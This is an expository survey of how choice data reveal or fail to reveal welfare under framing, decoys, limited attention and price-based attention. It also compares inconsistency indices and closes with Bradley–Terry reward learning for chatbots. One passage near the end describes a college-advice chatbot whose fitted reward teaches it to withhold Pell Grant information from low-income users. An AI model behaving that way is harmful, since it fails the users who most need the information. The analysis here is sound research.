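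The satisficer's ranking is never identifiable, since swapping any of the top k options changes nothing the analyst can see. One might still hope to rule out some bad frames. Even without a best frame, this can work in some models. If one frame makes the person confuse *a* with *b*, and another makes the same mistake and also gets *c* and *d* the wrong way round, the second is clearly worse. For the satisficer, though, even this is impossible, because the model has the *frame-cancellation property*:

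d(d(≻, f), g) = d(≻, g) for every welfare ranking ≻ and all frames f and g.

This means that if we treat the ranking displayed in frame f as a welfare ranking and distort it with frame g, we get the ranking that g would have produced from the original welfare ranking. For a satisficer, sorting the top k options by one list and then by another gives the same result as sorting them by the second list alone.

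The proof that no frame can then be ruled out starts with a welfare ranking ≻ that fits the data. Suppose a person with that ranking would display different rankings in frames f and g, and let s be the one displayed in f. By cancellation, someone whose welfare ranking is s would display the same ranking in every frame as someone whose welfare ranking is ≻, so s fits the data too. If s is the true welfare ranking, f causes no mistakes, because the person displays s there, while g causes at least one, because the person displays a different ranking. The analyst therefore can't show that g is at least as good as f. The same argument works for any two frames that differ in their effects, so none can be ruled out as worse than another.

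In the running example, the list with *a* first is right if the welfare ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, and the list with *b* first is right if the ranking is *b*, *a*, *c*. The choices made from each list support the ranking that would justify using that list.

Frame cancellation also holds for someone who always takes the default when choosing between two options. Observing such employees in the pension study under different defaults would never reveal whether they are better off enrolled. Frame cancellation fails for limited search. Someone with the welfare ranking *b*, *c*, *a* displays *c*, *b*, *a* when *c* is on the first page. Distorting the displayed ranking by putting *a* on the first page gives *a*, *c*, *b*, but the person would display *a*, *b*, *c* with *a* on the first page.

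Response times can help identify preferences when choices alone can't. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) considers how long people take to choose between two options in two frames, each favouring a different option. Suppose people answer faster the more strongly they lean towards an option, and each frame shifts everyone's leaning by the same amount. Someone who is truly indifferent then takes equally long in both frames, say t seconds. In the frame that favours the first option, the people who choose it within t seconds are those who really prefer it. The same is true of the second option in the other frame. The shares of people in these two groups must add up to 100 percent, which lets the analyst find t.

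In the privacy example, 65 percent of customers shared their data under opt-out and 60 percent refused under opt-in. If 45 percent shared within 20 seconds under opt-out and 55 percent refused within 20 seconds under opt-in, then 45 percent prefer to share. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two frames are equally strong.

### How many frames it takes

If every welfare ranking is identifiable, the remaining problem is how many frames it takes to find the best one. Benkert and Netzer let the analyst choose each new frame after seeing the results of earlier ones, and count the frames needed in the worst case.

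With three or more options, limited search needs only two frames, or three if the first page holds exactly half of the options and that half is an odd number. But the second frame has to be well chosen. In the running example, after seeing *a* on the first page, the analyst should have tried *c* next instead of *b*. The analyst also has to see enough choices in each frame to recover a full displayed ranking, which means hundreds of choices per frame for a shop with 100 products.

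Other models require far more frames. With m options there are m! possible strict rankings, and as long as at least two remain, some frame will eliminate at least one of them. The analyst therefore never needs more than m! − 1 frames. Benkert and Netzer construct a model that needs all of them, 23 for four options and 3,628,799 for ten, because each frame either confirms one particular ranking or rules out only that one. The model is artificial, and nobody has suggested that people behave this way, but it shows that identifying a ranking can take too many frames to be practical even when it is possible in theory.

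These counts come from the 2015 working paper. Benkert and Netzer's August 2016 revision still had results on the quantity of information and added an application to saving, according to its abstract. The abstract of the journal version, Benkert and Netzer (2018), keeps the division between models in which choices can reveal what a nudge requires and models in which they can't, but no longer mentions quantity. That division is the more important result. In an article from the University of Zurich, Netzer says nobody can conclusively judge whether nudging makes sense until economics, psychology and neuroscience allow a consistent assessment of it.

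This conclusion seems right for nudges that only reorder a list or change a default. Satisficing and limited search are both plausible accounts of how someone shops online, and they gave the same identified set in the running example. But a regulator could soon learn which page layout is best under one account and never learn it under the other.

### Highlighted products and population data

Shops often know only what share of customers bought each product. Cheung and Masatlioglu study what a shop can learn from these shares when its website highlights some products, for instance with a best-seller badge. In their *frame-dependent random utility model*, each customer values product x at u(x) and adds a bonus v(x) of zero or more if the site highlights it. The customer buys the product with the highest total. Values and bonuses can differ between customers in any way. Only the highlights change,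 and every product stays available.

For a single customer, the model implies that removing the highlight from a product they weren't buying never changes what they buy. Testing the model on a population is harder, and data that look reasonable can fail the test. In one example that fails, 70 percent of customers buy *a* when the site highlights nothing, 45 percent when it highlights only *b* or only *c*, and 10 percent when it highlights both.

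Highlighting *b* draws 25 percent of customers away from *a*, and so does highlighting *c*. Under the model, any customer who leaves *a* when the site highlights both would have left for at least one of them alone. At most 50 percent can therefore leave, and at least 20 percent should still buy *a*. Only 10 percent do, so no mix of customers who fit the model could have produced these figures.

The general test uses sums like 70 − 45 − 45 + 10, which is −10 here. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that the data fit the model if and only if none of these sums is negative. A full test requires the shares under every possible set of highlights, which means 1,024 sets for ten products, but a single negative sum refutes the model.

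When the data pass, they reveal some of the customer types but usually not all. In a second example there are only two products.

| Products highlighted | Share buying *a* |
|---|---|
| Both | 40% |
| Only *a* | 70% |
| Only *b* | 10% |
| Neither | 60% |

Anyone who buys *a* when the site highlights only *b* would buy *a* in every frame, so 10 percent of customers always buy *a*. Similarly, 30 percent always buy *b*. These are the consistent choosers, and the other 60 percent buy whichever item is highlighted alone. Within that 60 percent, a group making up 50 percent of all customers buys *a* when neither item is highlighted, and a group making up 30 percent of all customers buys *a* when both are. The overlap between these two groups can't be determined from the data, but it could be anywhere from 20 to 30 percent of all customers.

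A larger gap concerns welfare, because sales figures can't show which choices reveal what customers really prefer. With only the two frames that highlight a single product, Goldin and Reck's bounds would put the share who prefer *a* between 10 and 70 percent. Rubinstein and Salant treat highlighting as a pure distortion, so if customers choose an unhighlighted product over another, it must really be better. On that view, we should trust the choices made without highlights, and 60 percent of customers prefer *a*. But if a badge tells customers something true about quality, their choices when both products have one may be better evidence, and then only 40 percent prefer *a*.

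Cheung and Masatlioglu also offer a stricter version that recovers how much each highlight matters. Each product has a weight, which highlighting can increase. Its share of sales is its weight divided by the total weight of all products. Suppose a product's share rises from 20 to 50 percent when the site highlights it alone. The other products together have four times its original weight, so the highlight must have quadrupled its weight to match theirs. Data without highlights, plus data with each product highlighted once, determine all the weights up to a common scale.

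This precision comes mostly from the formula, which implies that highlighting *c* takes the same proportion of sales from *a* as from *b*. That is unlikely if *c* is a close substitute for *a* and nothing like *b*.

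## Reference points, decoys and limited attention

Highlighting a product can change what people buy, and so can adding one that hardly anyone wants. If a shop adds a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than product x but not clearly worse than product y, more customers may choose x. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this *attraction effect* in 1982.

If a person chooses y from {x, y} but x when the decoy is added, they have chosen each option while the other was available, so P\* does not rank x and y. Ranking them requires a theory of how the decoy affects the person.

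### How robust is the attraction effect?

In one experiment in *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), people chose between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516. Some also saw a decoy, a 23 percent chance of $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble in both probability and payoff. Adding the decoy doubled the share choosing the $516 gamble, from 14 to 28 percent.

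People with consistent preferences couldn't produce this result. Someone who prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one might switch to a new option when it is added, but has no reason to switch to the riskier gamble. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 14 percent of people would have taken the safer gamble from the pair and the riskier gamble from the set of three.

The effect disappeared when a shaded wheel, rather than a number, showed the chance of winning. With the wheel, the riskier gamble's share was 24 percent without the decoy and 26 percent with it. In a second experiment with different gambles, the decoy raised the share from 21 to 37 percent with numbers, but only from 34 to 35 percent with wheels.

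Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks to taste and photographs of hotel rooms, and found no attraction effect in any of them. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape cut the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. They also failed to replicate five published results that used less artificial options. Other researchers have reported the effect in some visual tasks, so it may not require numbers.

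The effect therefore seems real when people compare options on a few numerical scales, but doubtful in most ordinary shopping. It could still matter for choices such as insurance plans, which people often compare using tables of numbers.

### Recognising a decoy from choices

Unlike an experimenter, an analyst with ordinary data may not know which option is the decoy, or even which features people care about. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2015) developed a theory that identifies decoys from choices alone. Dean (2022) explains the theory in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*

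The person has a reward function u and several criteria, such as price and durability. From some menus they take the option with the highest u. In others, an option they don't choose serves as a *reference point*, and they take the option with the highest u among those at least as good as the reference on every criterion. A decoy for x works because x is at least as good as the decoy on every criterion and the rival option y is not, so the person doesn't consider y.

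The analyst starts with choices from pairs, which reveal the order of u. In a pair, the reference could only be the option the person rejects. Every option matches itself on every criterion, so comparing the reference with itself can't rule it out. The person must therefore have rejected it because it has a lower u.

Suppose a person chooses y from {x, y} but x from {x, y, z}. In the theory, z is then a *revealed reference* for x, because adding it switched the choice from y to x. The choice from {x, y} still shows that u(y) > u(x), so if u measures welfare, the decoy z led the person to a worse option.

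The analyst can infer from the reversal that y falls short of z on some criterion, but not which one. When the option chosen from a larger menu also has the highest u, the analyst can't tell whether there was no reference or one that excluded only options with lower u.

Treating u as welfare is a further assumption. If the person learns something about the other two options from the third, the choice from the larger menu may be better evidence of welfare.

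The theory doesn't allow choices from pairs to form a cycle, so it can't account for Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1, in which the person takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

### Loss aversion as a preference or a mistake

Some reference points come from outside the menu. People who own a mug may be less willing to part with it than others are to buy one, although everyone faces the same choice between a mug and money. Dean notes that a theory in which the menu determines the reference point can't easily explain this.

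Expectations are another possible source. In a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people compare outcomes with what they expected, and losses weigh more than gains. Suppose a shopper values earmuffs at $10 and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If the shopper expects to buy them, going without feels like losing $20, so they will pay up to $20. If they expect not to buy, every dollar spent feels like two, so they will pay at most $5. At any price between $5 and $20, the shopper does whatever they expected to do.

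If the extra weight on losses is a mistake, the shopper should buy at any price below $10. If it reflects how bad losses really are for the shopper, both choices are right given what the shopper expected. In that case, the expectation changes how good the options are, so it isn't a frame, and the choices don't contradict each other.

Daniel Reck and Arthur Seibold study such problems in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2023). An invented retirement example shows why the judgment about losses matters. A worker can retire at 64 or work another year for an extra $4,000. The worker values the year of free time at $5,000, feels losses twice as strongly as gains, and retires at 64 when that is the official retirement age. The government then makes 65 the official age without changing any payments. Forgoing the $4,000 now feels like losing $8,000, so the worker stays until 65. A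 second worker values the free time at $10,000 and retires at 64 under either official age.

| Event | If loss aversion is a mistake | If loss aversion is a real preference |
|---|---|---|
| After the change, someone persuades the first worker to retire at 64 | Gains $1,000 | Loses $3,000 |
| The official age rises for the second worker, who still retires at 64 | No effect | Loses $4,000 |

Both views predict the same retirement dates, so data on when people retire can't show which one is right.

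Changing a reference point can also push different people in opposite directions. In a 2019 experiment described by Dean, Goette and colleagues first estimated that 36 percent of participants were loss-averse and 24 percent were "gain-loving", meaning that they weighed gains more heavily than losses. Participants then received an item they might be able to trade. When the chance of a forced trade rose from zero to 50 percent, the share who traded rose from 33 to 49 percent among loss-averse people and fell from 43 to 18 percent among gain-loving people. This violates the monotonicity assumption behind Goldin and Reck's narrower bounds, which is that a frame moves everyone in the same direction.

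People may also have different attitudes to risk in different settings. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (Cattaneo, Ma and Masatlioglu, 2023) shows how price changes could reveal how common this is. Suppose people choose a high or low deductible, the part of a loss they pay themselves, on each of two insurance policies. Each policy's price sets a limit on how risk-averse someone can be and still choose the high deductible. Someone with the same attitude to risk for both policies chooses both high deductibles only if their risk aversion is below the lower limit, so small changes in the higher limit don't affect that choice. When price changes reverse which limit is lower, these people abruptly stop responding to one price and start responding to the other. People with a separate attitude for each policy respond smoothly, so the size of the jump helps reveal the share of each type.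 The method requires prices that vary enough, for reasons unrelated to people's preferences, and a correct list of the possible types of utility function.

### What a change of choice reveals about attention

A contradiction can also arise because someone overlooked an option. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) model a person who has one fixed ranking and takes the best option they notice. Without some limit on what the person might overlook, choices would reveal nothing about the ranking, since the person could have noticed only the option they took.

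The key assumption in "Revealed Attention" (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) is that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options they notice. This holds for someone who is unaware of the options they overlook, or who looks only at the first page of search results.

Suppose a person takes x from a menu but takes something else once z is removed. If they hadn't noticed z, removing it wouldn't have changed which options they noticed, and they would have taken x again. So they must have noticed z and still taken x, which means they prefer x to z. The analyst can chain such comparisons together, and if they form a cycle, the theory is false.

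These comparisons are all that the choices reveal. Any ranking that respects them produces exactly the observed choices if, on every menu, the person notices only the option they choose and everything ranked below it. Removing an unnoticed option would never change the choice, because a change would have shown that the option ranked below the chosen one, and the person would then have noticed it. What the person notices therefore also satisfies the key assumption.

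The theory leads to a different conclusion about decoys. Suppose someone takes the competitor when choosing between the target and the competitor, and the target when the decoy is also there. Each of the two also beats the decoy in a pair. Ignoring ties, the same four choices leave three different identified sets:

| Linking assumption | What the choices reveal | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|
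| Rewards respect P\* | Target and competitor are both better than the decoy | 2 |
| Revealed reference | Competitor is best, then target, then decoy | 1 |
| Revealed attention | Target is better than the decoy | 3 |

Under revealed attention, the person may prefer the competitor but overlook it when the decoy is there, or prefer the target but notice it only then. The person could even prefer the decoy to the competitor, if they overlooked the decoy when choosing between the two.

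Revealed attention can also explain Example 1. The person chooses *a* from all three options and *c* when *b* is removed, so *a* is better than *b*. But *c* could rank anywhere, whereas it ranks last under rewards that respect P\*.

### Where attention and P\* disagree

Masatlioglu and colleagues invent a supermarket in which P\* gives the wrong answer. Its first aisle holds at most two products. Products y and z go there whenever they are in stock, and x is too bulky to share an aisle with y. Product t goes there only if the others leave space. A customer whose true ranking, from best to worst, is t, x, z, y visits only the first aisle.

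| In stock | In the first aisle | Customer takes |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, y, z | y, z | z |
| x, y, t | y, t | t |
| x, y | y | y |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

The customer never takes x when y is in stock, because x is then in the second aisle. P\* therefore ranks y above x.

Revealed attention gets this right. With everything in stock, the customer takes z, and removing y changes the choice to x, so z is better than y. Removing z as well changes the choice from x to t, so x is better than z and therefore better than y.

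With choices from every possible menu, P\* also ranks z and t above y, so every reward function that respects P\* ranks x last, although x is really second. This leaves two possible strict rankings, both wrong. Revealed attention leaves four, including the true one, because t could go anywhere in the ranking.

The result depends on the assumption about attention. On a crowded shelf, removing one unnoticed product might help a shopper notice another. If the shopper then changed their choice, the analyst would wrongly conclude that they had seen and rejected the removed product. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice are special cases of this one, so a good fit doesn't prove that inattention caused the contradictions.

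Under the theory, perfectly consistent choices are compatible with every preference ranking, because the person might have noticed only the options they took. Goldin and Reck, by contrast, treat consistent choices as the best evidence of preference.

Eye-tracking or website records may help by showing that the person saw an option they rejected. If the analyst can assume that people always notice at least two options, then choices from pairs reveal the whole ranking. In the decoy example, this assumption gives the same answer as revealed reference theory.

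### The cost of a price rise when attention depends on price

An analyst judging a tax or subsidy may need to know only how much a price change costs people. This cost can be easier to identify than their preferences, but it still depends on what people noticed.

Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, studies people who consider a product only if its price is below a personal threshold. They can either buy the product or not. They have the same income and preferences and differ only in their thresholds.

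Suppose two-thirds of people buy at $1, one-third at $2 and nobody at $3 or above, with sales falling steadily in between. If the price rises from $1 to $2, the third who never bought lose nothing, and the third who keep buying lose $1 each. The two models disagree about the third who stop buying:

- *Everyone pays attention, but tastes differ:* each of these people stops buying when the price reaches what the product is worth to them. They lose between nothing and $1 each, or 50 cents on average.
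- *Tastes are the same, but attention differs:* some people still buy at prices just below $3, so the product must be worth at least $3 to everyone. Those who stop buying lose at least $2 each, because the higher price made them overlook something they would still have wanted.

The average loss across the whole population is 50 cents in the first case and at least $1 in the second, but both cases are consistent with the same sales figures.

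Patel's method gives an exact loss if some people would pay attention at any price. The lowest price at which nobody buys is then what the product is worth to everyone. Without that assumption, this price is only a lower bound on the product's worth, because sales may have stopped when the last person stopped paying attention.

The assumption of identical preferences matters because it lets the analyst use the choices of people who buy at high prices to work out what everyone else lost. Patel acknowledges that judging people's welfare from other people's choices is unappealing.

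### Bounds when nobody knows which options people considered

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, let people differ in both preferences and attention. They show that if a price change doesn't affect which options people consider, the analyst can work out the full distribution of losses without knowing what anyone considered. A person's loss is the payment that would make them as well off as before the change.

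One example is the end of the American tax credits for clean vehicles. Suppose buyers can keep their old car or buy one of three vehicles, whose prices rise by $0, $3,750 and $7,500. To find the share of buyers for whom $5,000 would be enough compensation, the analyst predicts what people would choose with $5,000 more income if the third vehicle's price rose by only $5,000 and the other prices rose as planned.

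The third vehicle then leaves a buyer with the same amount of money as before the credits ended. If a buyer still chooses the third vehicle, they prefer the old deal to anything available after the change with $5,000 in compensation, so $5,000 isn't enough for them, but it is enough for everyone else. This works whatever vehicles a buyer considered, as long as they would consider the same ones in every case.

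If prices rise by different amounts Δ, the analyst adds *a* to income and raises each price by *a* or Δ, whichever is smaller. The share of people who then choose an option with Δ ≤ *a* is the share for whom *a* is enough to compensate for the price rises. The analyst needs to know demand at these prices and incomes, which may mean extrapolating from the available data.

Preferences remain unidentified because, as Bhattacharya and Martin prove, an option someone never considers is indistinguishable from one they always find worse than the alternatives. The difference doesn't affect the cost of a price change, but it would matter for an information campaign, which could help people who had never heard of a vehicle but not those who had seen it and disliked it.

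If higher prices make people consider fewer options, as they do when online shoppers filter by price, the analyst can only bound the losses. Let B(*a*) be the share of people for whom compensation *a* is enough, as calculated by the method above. The true share is at most B(*a*), and at least B(*a*) minus the proportion of people who stopped considering an option. In the vehicle example, if that proportion is at most 10 percent, $7,500 is enough for at least 90 percent of buyers.

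The average loss may still have no upper limit. Suppose 10 percent of buyers stop considering a vehicle as soon as its price rises. The sales figures could be the same whether losing that vehicle cost them $8,000 or $80,000 each.

The same applies to Patel's example, where a third of people stop considering the product when its price rises from $1 to $2. Bhattacharya and Martin's bounds imply that at least two-thirds of people lose no more than $1, but they don't limit how much the others lose.

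Surveys taken before and after a price change can help estimate how many people stopped considering a product, even if the surveys don't follow the same people. If the share of buyers considering one vehicle falls by 4 points and the share considering another falls by 6, then between 6 and 10 percent of buyers dropped at least one of them, depending on how many dropped both.

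## Best-fitting rankings for contradictory choices

Theories of decoys and attention explain contradictory choices through a specific mechanism. An analyst without such a theory can treat some of the choices as unexplained mistakes, find the single ranking that comes closest to all the choices, and use the mismatch to measure how inconsistent the person is. Unlike P\*, this method ranks every pair of options. But the result depends on how often the analyst saw each choice, and so on which frames were common.

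### Measuring the mismatch

Economists have proposed several indices of inconsistency. Each assigns every ranking a penalty based on the choices that contradict it, and the best-fitting ranking has the lowest penalty. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) compare the older indices with their own, the swaps index.

- *Houtman and Maks (1985):* the cost is the share of choices the analyst must drop for the rest to fit the ranking.
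- *Afriat (1973):* this index is for shopping data. The cost is the smallest percentage cut that, applied to every budget, puts every better bundle the shopper passed over out of reach.
- *Varian (1990):* the cut can differ between shopping trips, and the cost is the average cut.
- *Swaps index:* the cost is the average number of available options that the ranking puts above the chosen one.

Suppose a shopper makes ten trips, and two of them contradict some ranking. On one trip, the shopper passed over one higher-ranked bundle, which a 5 percent budget cut would have made unaffordable. On the other, they passed over three higher-ranked bundles, and only a 20 percent cut would have made all three unaffordable.

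| Index | Calculation | Cost of this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman and Maks | 2 trips out of 10 | 0.20 |
| Afriat | Largest cut | 0.20 |
| Varian | (5% + 20%) / 10 | 0.025 |
| Swaps | (1 + 3) / 10 | 0.40 |

To write the swaps index as a formula, let f(X, x) be the share of observations in which the person faces menu X and chooses x. The index is

I(f) = min over all rankings ≻ of Σ f(X, x) · |{y ∈ X : y ≻ x}|,

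where the sum covers every menu and every choice from it. The bars count the options in X that rank above x.

Apesteguia and Ballester object that budget cuts measure prices, which may have little to do with welfare. If the best bundle is also the cheapest, Varian's index has the same value whether the shopper chooses the second-best bundle or the worst. Houtman and Maks's index doesn't distinguish these cases either.

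The indices can rank real people differently. Apesteguia and Ballester used data from an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose from 11 menus. Seventy of them were consistent. Among the rest, the swaps index ranked people almost exactly as Houtman and Maks's index did (a rank correlation of 0.97), but its ranking matched Afriat's much less closely (0.51). Making one participant's choices consistent required either dropping two choices or making five swaps. For another participant, it required three of either. The first participant is therefore less consistent than the second by the swaps index, but more consistent by Houtman and Maks's.

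### When the best ranking flips

In the running example, the person ranks *a*, *b*, *c* when *a* comes first and *b*, *a*, *c* when *b* comes first. Let q be the share of observations in which *a* comes first, and suppose the four menus with at least two options are equally common in each frame.

The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* fits every choice made with *a* first. With *b* first, the person contradicts it by taking *b* from {*a*, *b*} and from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. These are half of the choices in that frame, and each passes over one higher-ranked option, so the loss is (1 − q)/2. By the same reasoning, the loss for *b*, *a*, *c* is q/2. The table gives the losses for all six rankings at three values of q.

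| Ranking | *a* first in 80% of observations | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **0.10** | **0.25** | 0.40 |
| b, a, c | 0.40 | **0.25** | **0.10** |
| a, c, b | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| b, c, a | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| c, a, b | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| c, b, a | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best-fitting ranking of *a* and *b* flips when q passes one half, while *c* stays last for every q. By this ranking, *a* is better for the customer if a shop lists *a* first on 51 percent of days, but *b* is better if the shop does so on 49 percent, even though nothing about the customer has changed.

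### Pairs of options and the link to voting

When every menu has two options, the chooser can pass over at most one better option. The swaps index then equals Houtman and Maks's index, and the best ranking is the one that the fewest choices contradict. John Kemeny proposed the same rule in 1959 for combining voters' rankings into one. Here each frame corresponds to a voter, weighted by its number of observations.

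If two frames display different rankings but offer the same mix of pairs, the ranking from the more common frame always fits best. With three frames, there may be no ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose three equally common frames display the rankings *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three put *a* above *b*, two put *b* above *c*, and two put *c* above *a*. The analyst therefore has to compare whole rankings instead of settling each pair separately.

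Finding the best-fitting ranking quickly becomes hard as the number of options grows, because ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings and twenty have more than two quintillion. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the task is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, which economists have long used to arrange industries from suppliers to customers. That problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Larger menus lead to the same problem, since the swaps index depends only on how often the person chose each option while each other option was available. Exact algorithms can solve many practical cases, and faster approximations exist for the rest.

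Researchers now use this count to test language models. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asks models to compare pairs of items in both orders, then ranks the items so that as few answers as possible contradict the ranking. Small changes to the prompt changed both the models' answers and how reproducible those answers were.

### The case for counting swaps

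Apesteguia and Ballester list seven properties and prove that only the swaps index has all of them, apart from the choice of units. Several are hard to object to. For example, the index is zero exactly when the choices are consistent, and renaming the options doesn't change it.

Houtman and Maks's index has six of the seven properties. It lacks *disjoint composition*, which applies when otherwise consistent data contain a few mistakes. This property requires that choosing *c* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}, when *c* is the worst option, add as much to the index as choosing *c* once from {*a*, *c*} and once from {*b*, *c*}. Apesteguia and Ballester defend the property by arguing that economists base welfare judgments on comparisons between pairs.

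This is the most debatable of the seven. Someone who takes *c* from three options has made one decision and perhaps one mistake. Counting it as two mistakes makes sense if passing over more options means a bigger loss, but *c* may be nearly as good as the other two. The index also weights every swap equally, however close the options are. Apesteguia and Ballester offer versions with different weights for analysts who know more about the options, but the weights can't be inferred from the choices alone.

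These properties specify how to measure inconsistency, but they give no reason to think that the best-fitting ranking is the welfare ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester connect the two in a separate theorem. It assumes that, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one from the menus that contain both, and strictly more often if the data include the menu with just those two. Under this assumption, no ranking fits the data better than the welfare ranking. If the data include every menu, all other rankings fit worse.

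The condition holds for several standard models of error. In one, the person misjudges each option by a random amount drawn from the same distribution. In another, they accidentally choose an option they didn't intend with some probability. The condition can fail when people overlook options. If someone always notices y but notices the better option x only 20 percent of the time, they choose y from the pair 80 percent of the time, and the best-fitting ranking places y above x.

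Frames can break the condition in the same way, because a frame pushes choices in one direction every time it appears. If *b* is truly better in the running example but *a* comes first in 70 percent of observations, the person mostly takes *a*. The theorem therefore supports the method when mistakes are random, but most reversals in this literature are poorly described as random mistakes.

### Frequent choices and rare ones

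The best-fitting ranking can contradict P\*. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with three options and four menus, shown here with numbers filled in.

| Menu | Choice | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | 40% |
| {y, z} | y | 40% |
| {x, y, z} | y | 10% |
| {x, z} | z | 10% |

The ranking x, y, z contradicts only the two rare choices, so its loss is 0.20. Every other ranking contradicts at least one common choice and has a loss of at least 0.40. But under P\*, y is above z and z is above x, because the person never chose x when z was available. So every reward function consistent with P\* ranks x last, although x comes first in the best-fitting ranking.

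If the rare choices were slips, the ranking x, y, z is sensible. But a choice may be common only because the menu or the frame was common. Facing {x, y} four times as often as {x, z} doesn't make a person's choice of x from {x, y} more reliable evidence of their welfare. Whoever controls the presentation can also influence the result. If a shop nearly always lists its own brand first, its data will show customers who nearly always seem to prefer that brand.

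### Keeping every ranking that fits nearly as well

An analyst can be more cautious by keeping every ranking whose loss is within some tolerance of the lowest, which again gives a set of possible rankings. In the running example, the losses of *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *a*, *c* differ by the distance between q and one half. With a tolerance of 0.1, both rankings stay in the set if *a* comes first in 40 to 60 percent of observations. No other ranking stays in the set, so the analyst can still conclude that *c* is worst.

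Outside that range, the set contains only the ranking from the more common frame. A larger tolerance doesn't fix this. Suppose *a* comes first in 90 percent of observations. Then *b*, *a*, *c* fits worse than the best ranking by 0.40, but *a*, *c*, *b* fits worse by only 0.275. Any tolerance that keeps *b*, *a*, *c* also keeps *a*, *c*, *b*, even though the person chose *b* over *c* every time. The same problem arises whenever one frame supplies more than 80 percent of the data.

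A tolerance works better for contradictions caused by random slips than for those caused by framing. Analysts who have recorded the frames can avoid the problem by fitting a ranking within each frame, which recovers the two displayed rankings whatever the mix of frames. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest caution when even the best-fitting ranking fits the choices poorly. The analyst could then limit conclusions to options with few contradictions, or use a specific model of how people make mistakes.

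### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons also fit one reward function to choices that may contradict each other. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone picks *a* over *b* is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

This probability depends only on the reward gap, r(a) − r(b). A gap of zero means an even chance, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the formula follows if people judge each option with a random error from a particular bell-like distribution. Developers look for the rewards that make the observed comparisons most likely. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so developers also need to hold one option's reward fixed. In tasks with many steps, rewards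 are ambiguous in further ways.

With two options, the fitted gap has a simple formula. If a share p of people pick *a*, the best fit is the gap at which the model predicts exactly p, which is

r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the earlier privacy example, 40 percent of customers shared their data under an opt-in policy and 65 percent under an opt-out policy. If an analyst pools the data without recording the policy, the fitted reward for sharing depends on the proportion of customers under each policy.

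| Share of data from opt-out | Pooled share who share their data | Fitted gap in favour of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 20% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 52.5% | +0.10 |
| 80% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 100% | 65% | +0.62 |

The sign of the gap changes when 40 percent of the data comes from the opt-out framing. More data would only make the answer look more certain, because the sign would still depend on the mix. With 100,000 customers and an even mix, the standard error is about 0.006, so a gap of +0.10 would look conclusive.

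The size of the gap is also misleading. Under the model, +0.10 means that a typical customer finds the two options almost equally good and could easily choose either. But if nobody goes against the default, 75 percent of these customers would make the same choice under both policies, and they may care a great deal about it.

If the analyst records the policy for each choice, they can fit a gap of −0.41 under opt-in and +0.62 under opt-out, and neither number depends on the mix of policies. Getting a single reward from them requires an assumption about how much each policy distorts choices. The data are consistent with a true gap of about +0.11 if the two policies have equal and opposite effects, −0.41 if opt-in has no effect, and +0.62 if opt-out has no effect.

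### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. An unrecorded frame is hidden context, and so is the identity of the person answering.

With unlimited data and every pair equally common, the Bradley–Terry model provably ranks options by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability that people pick the option over each alternative, and it matches the voting rule of the same name. The Borda ranking can differ from the swaps index's ranking. For example, suppose 60 percent of comparisons come from a frame that displays x, y, z and the other 40 percent from one that displays y, z, x.

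| Option | Chosen over the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| x | 60% over y, 60% over z | 60% |
| y | 40% over x, 100% over z | 70% |
| z | 40% over x, 0% over y | 20% |

The swaps index ranks x first, because x wins most comparisons against each alternative. The Bradley–Terry model ranks y first, because y always beats z. Both rankings are the "best fit" to the same choices, so an analyst would need a further reason to prefer one.

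Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the best-fitting ranking can differ from the ranking by average welfare. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, but the low-income minority benefits greatly from this information. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point of welfare from seeing it and 20 percent gain 20 points. Showing it raises average welfare by 3.2 points, but the fitted reward gap is −1.39, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

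If the minority gained just 2 points, showing the information would lower average welfare by 0.4 points, yet users would give the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only comparisons will, in some case like this, rank options in a different order from their average welfare.

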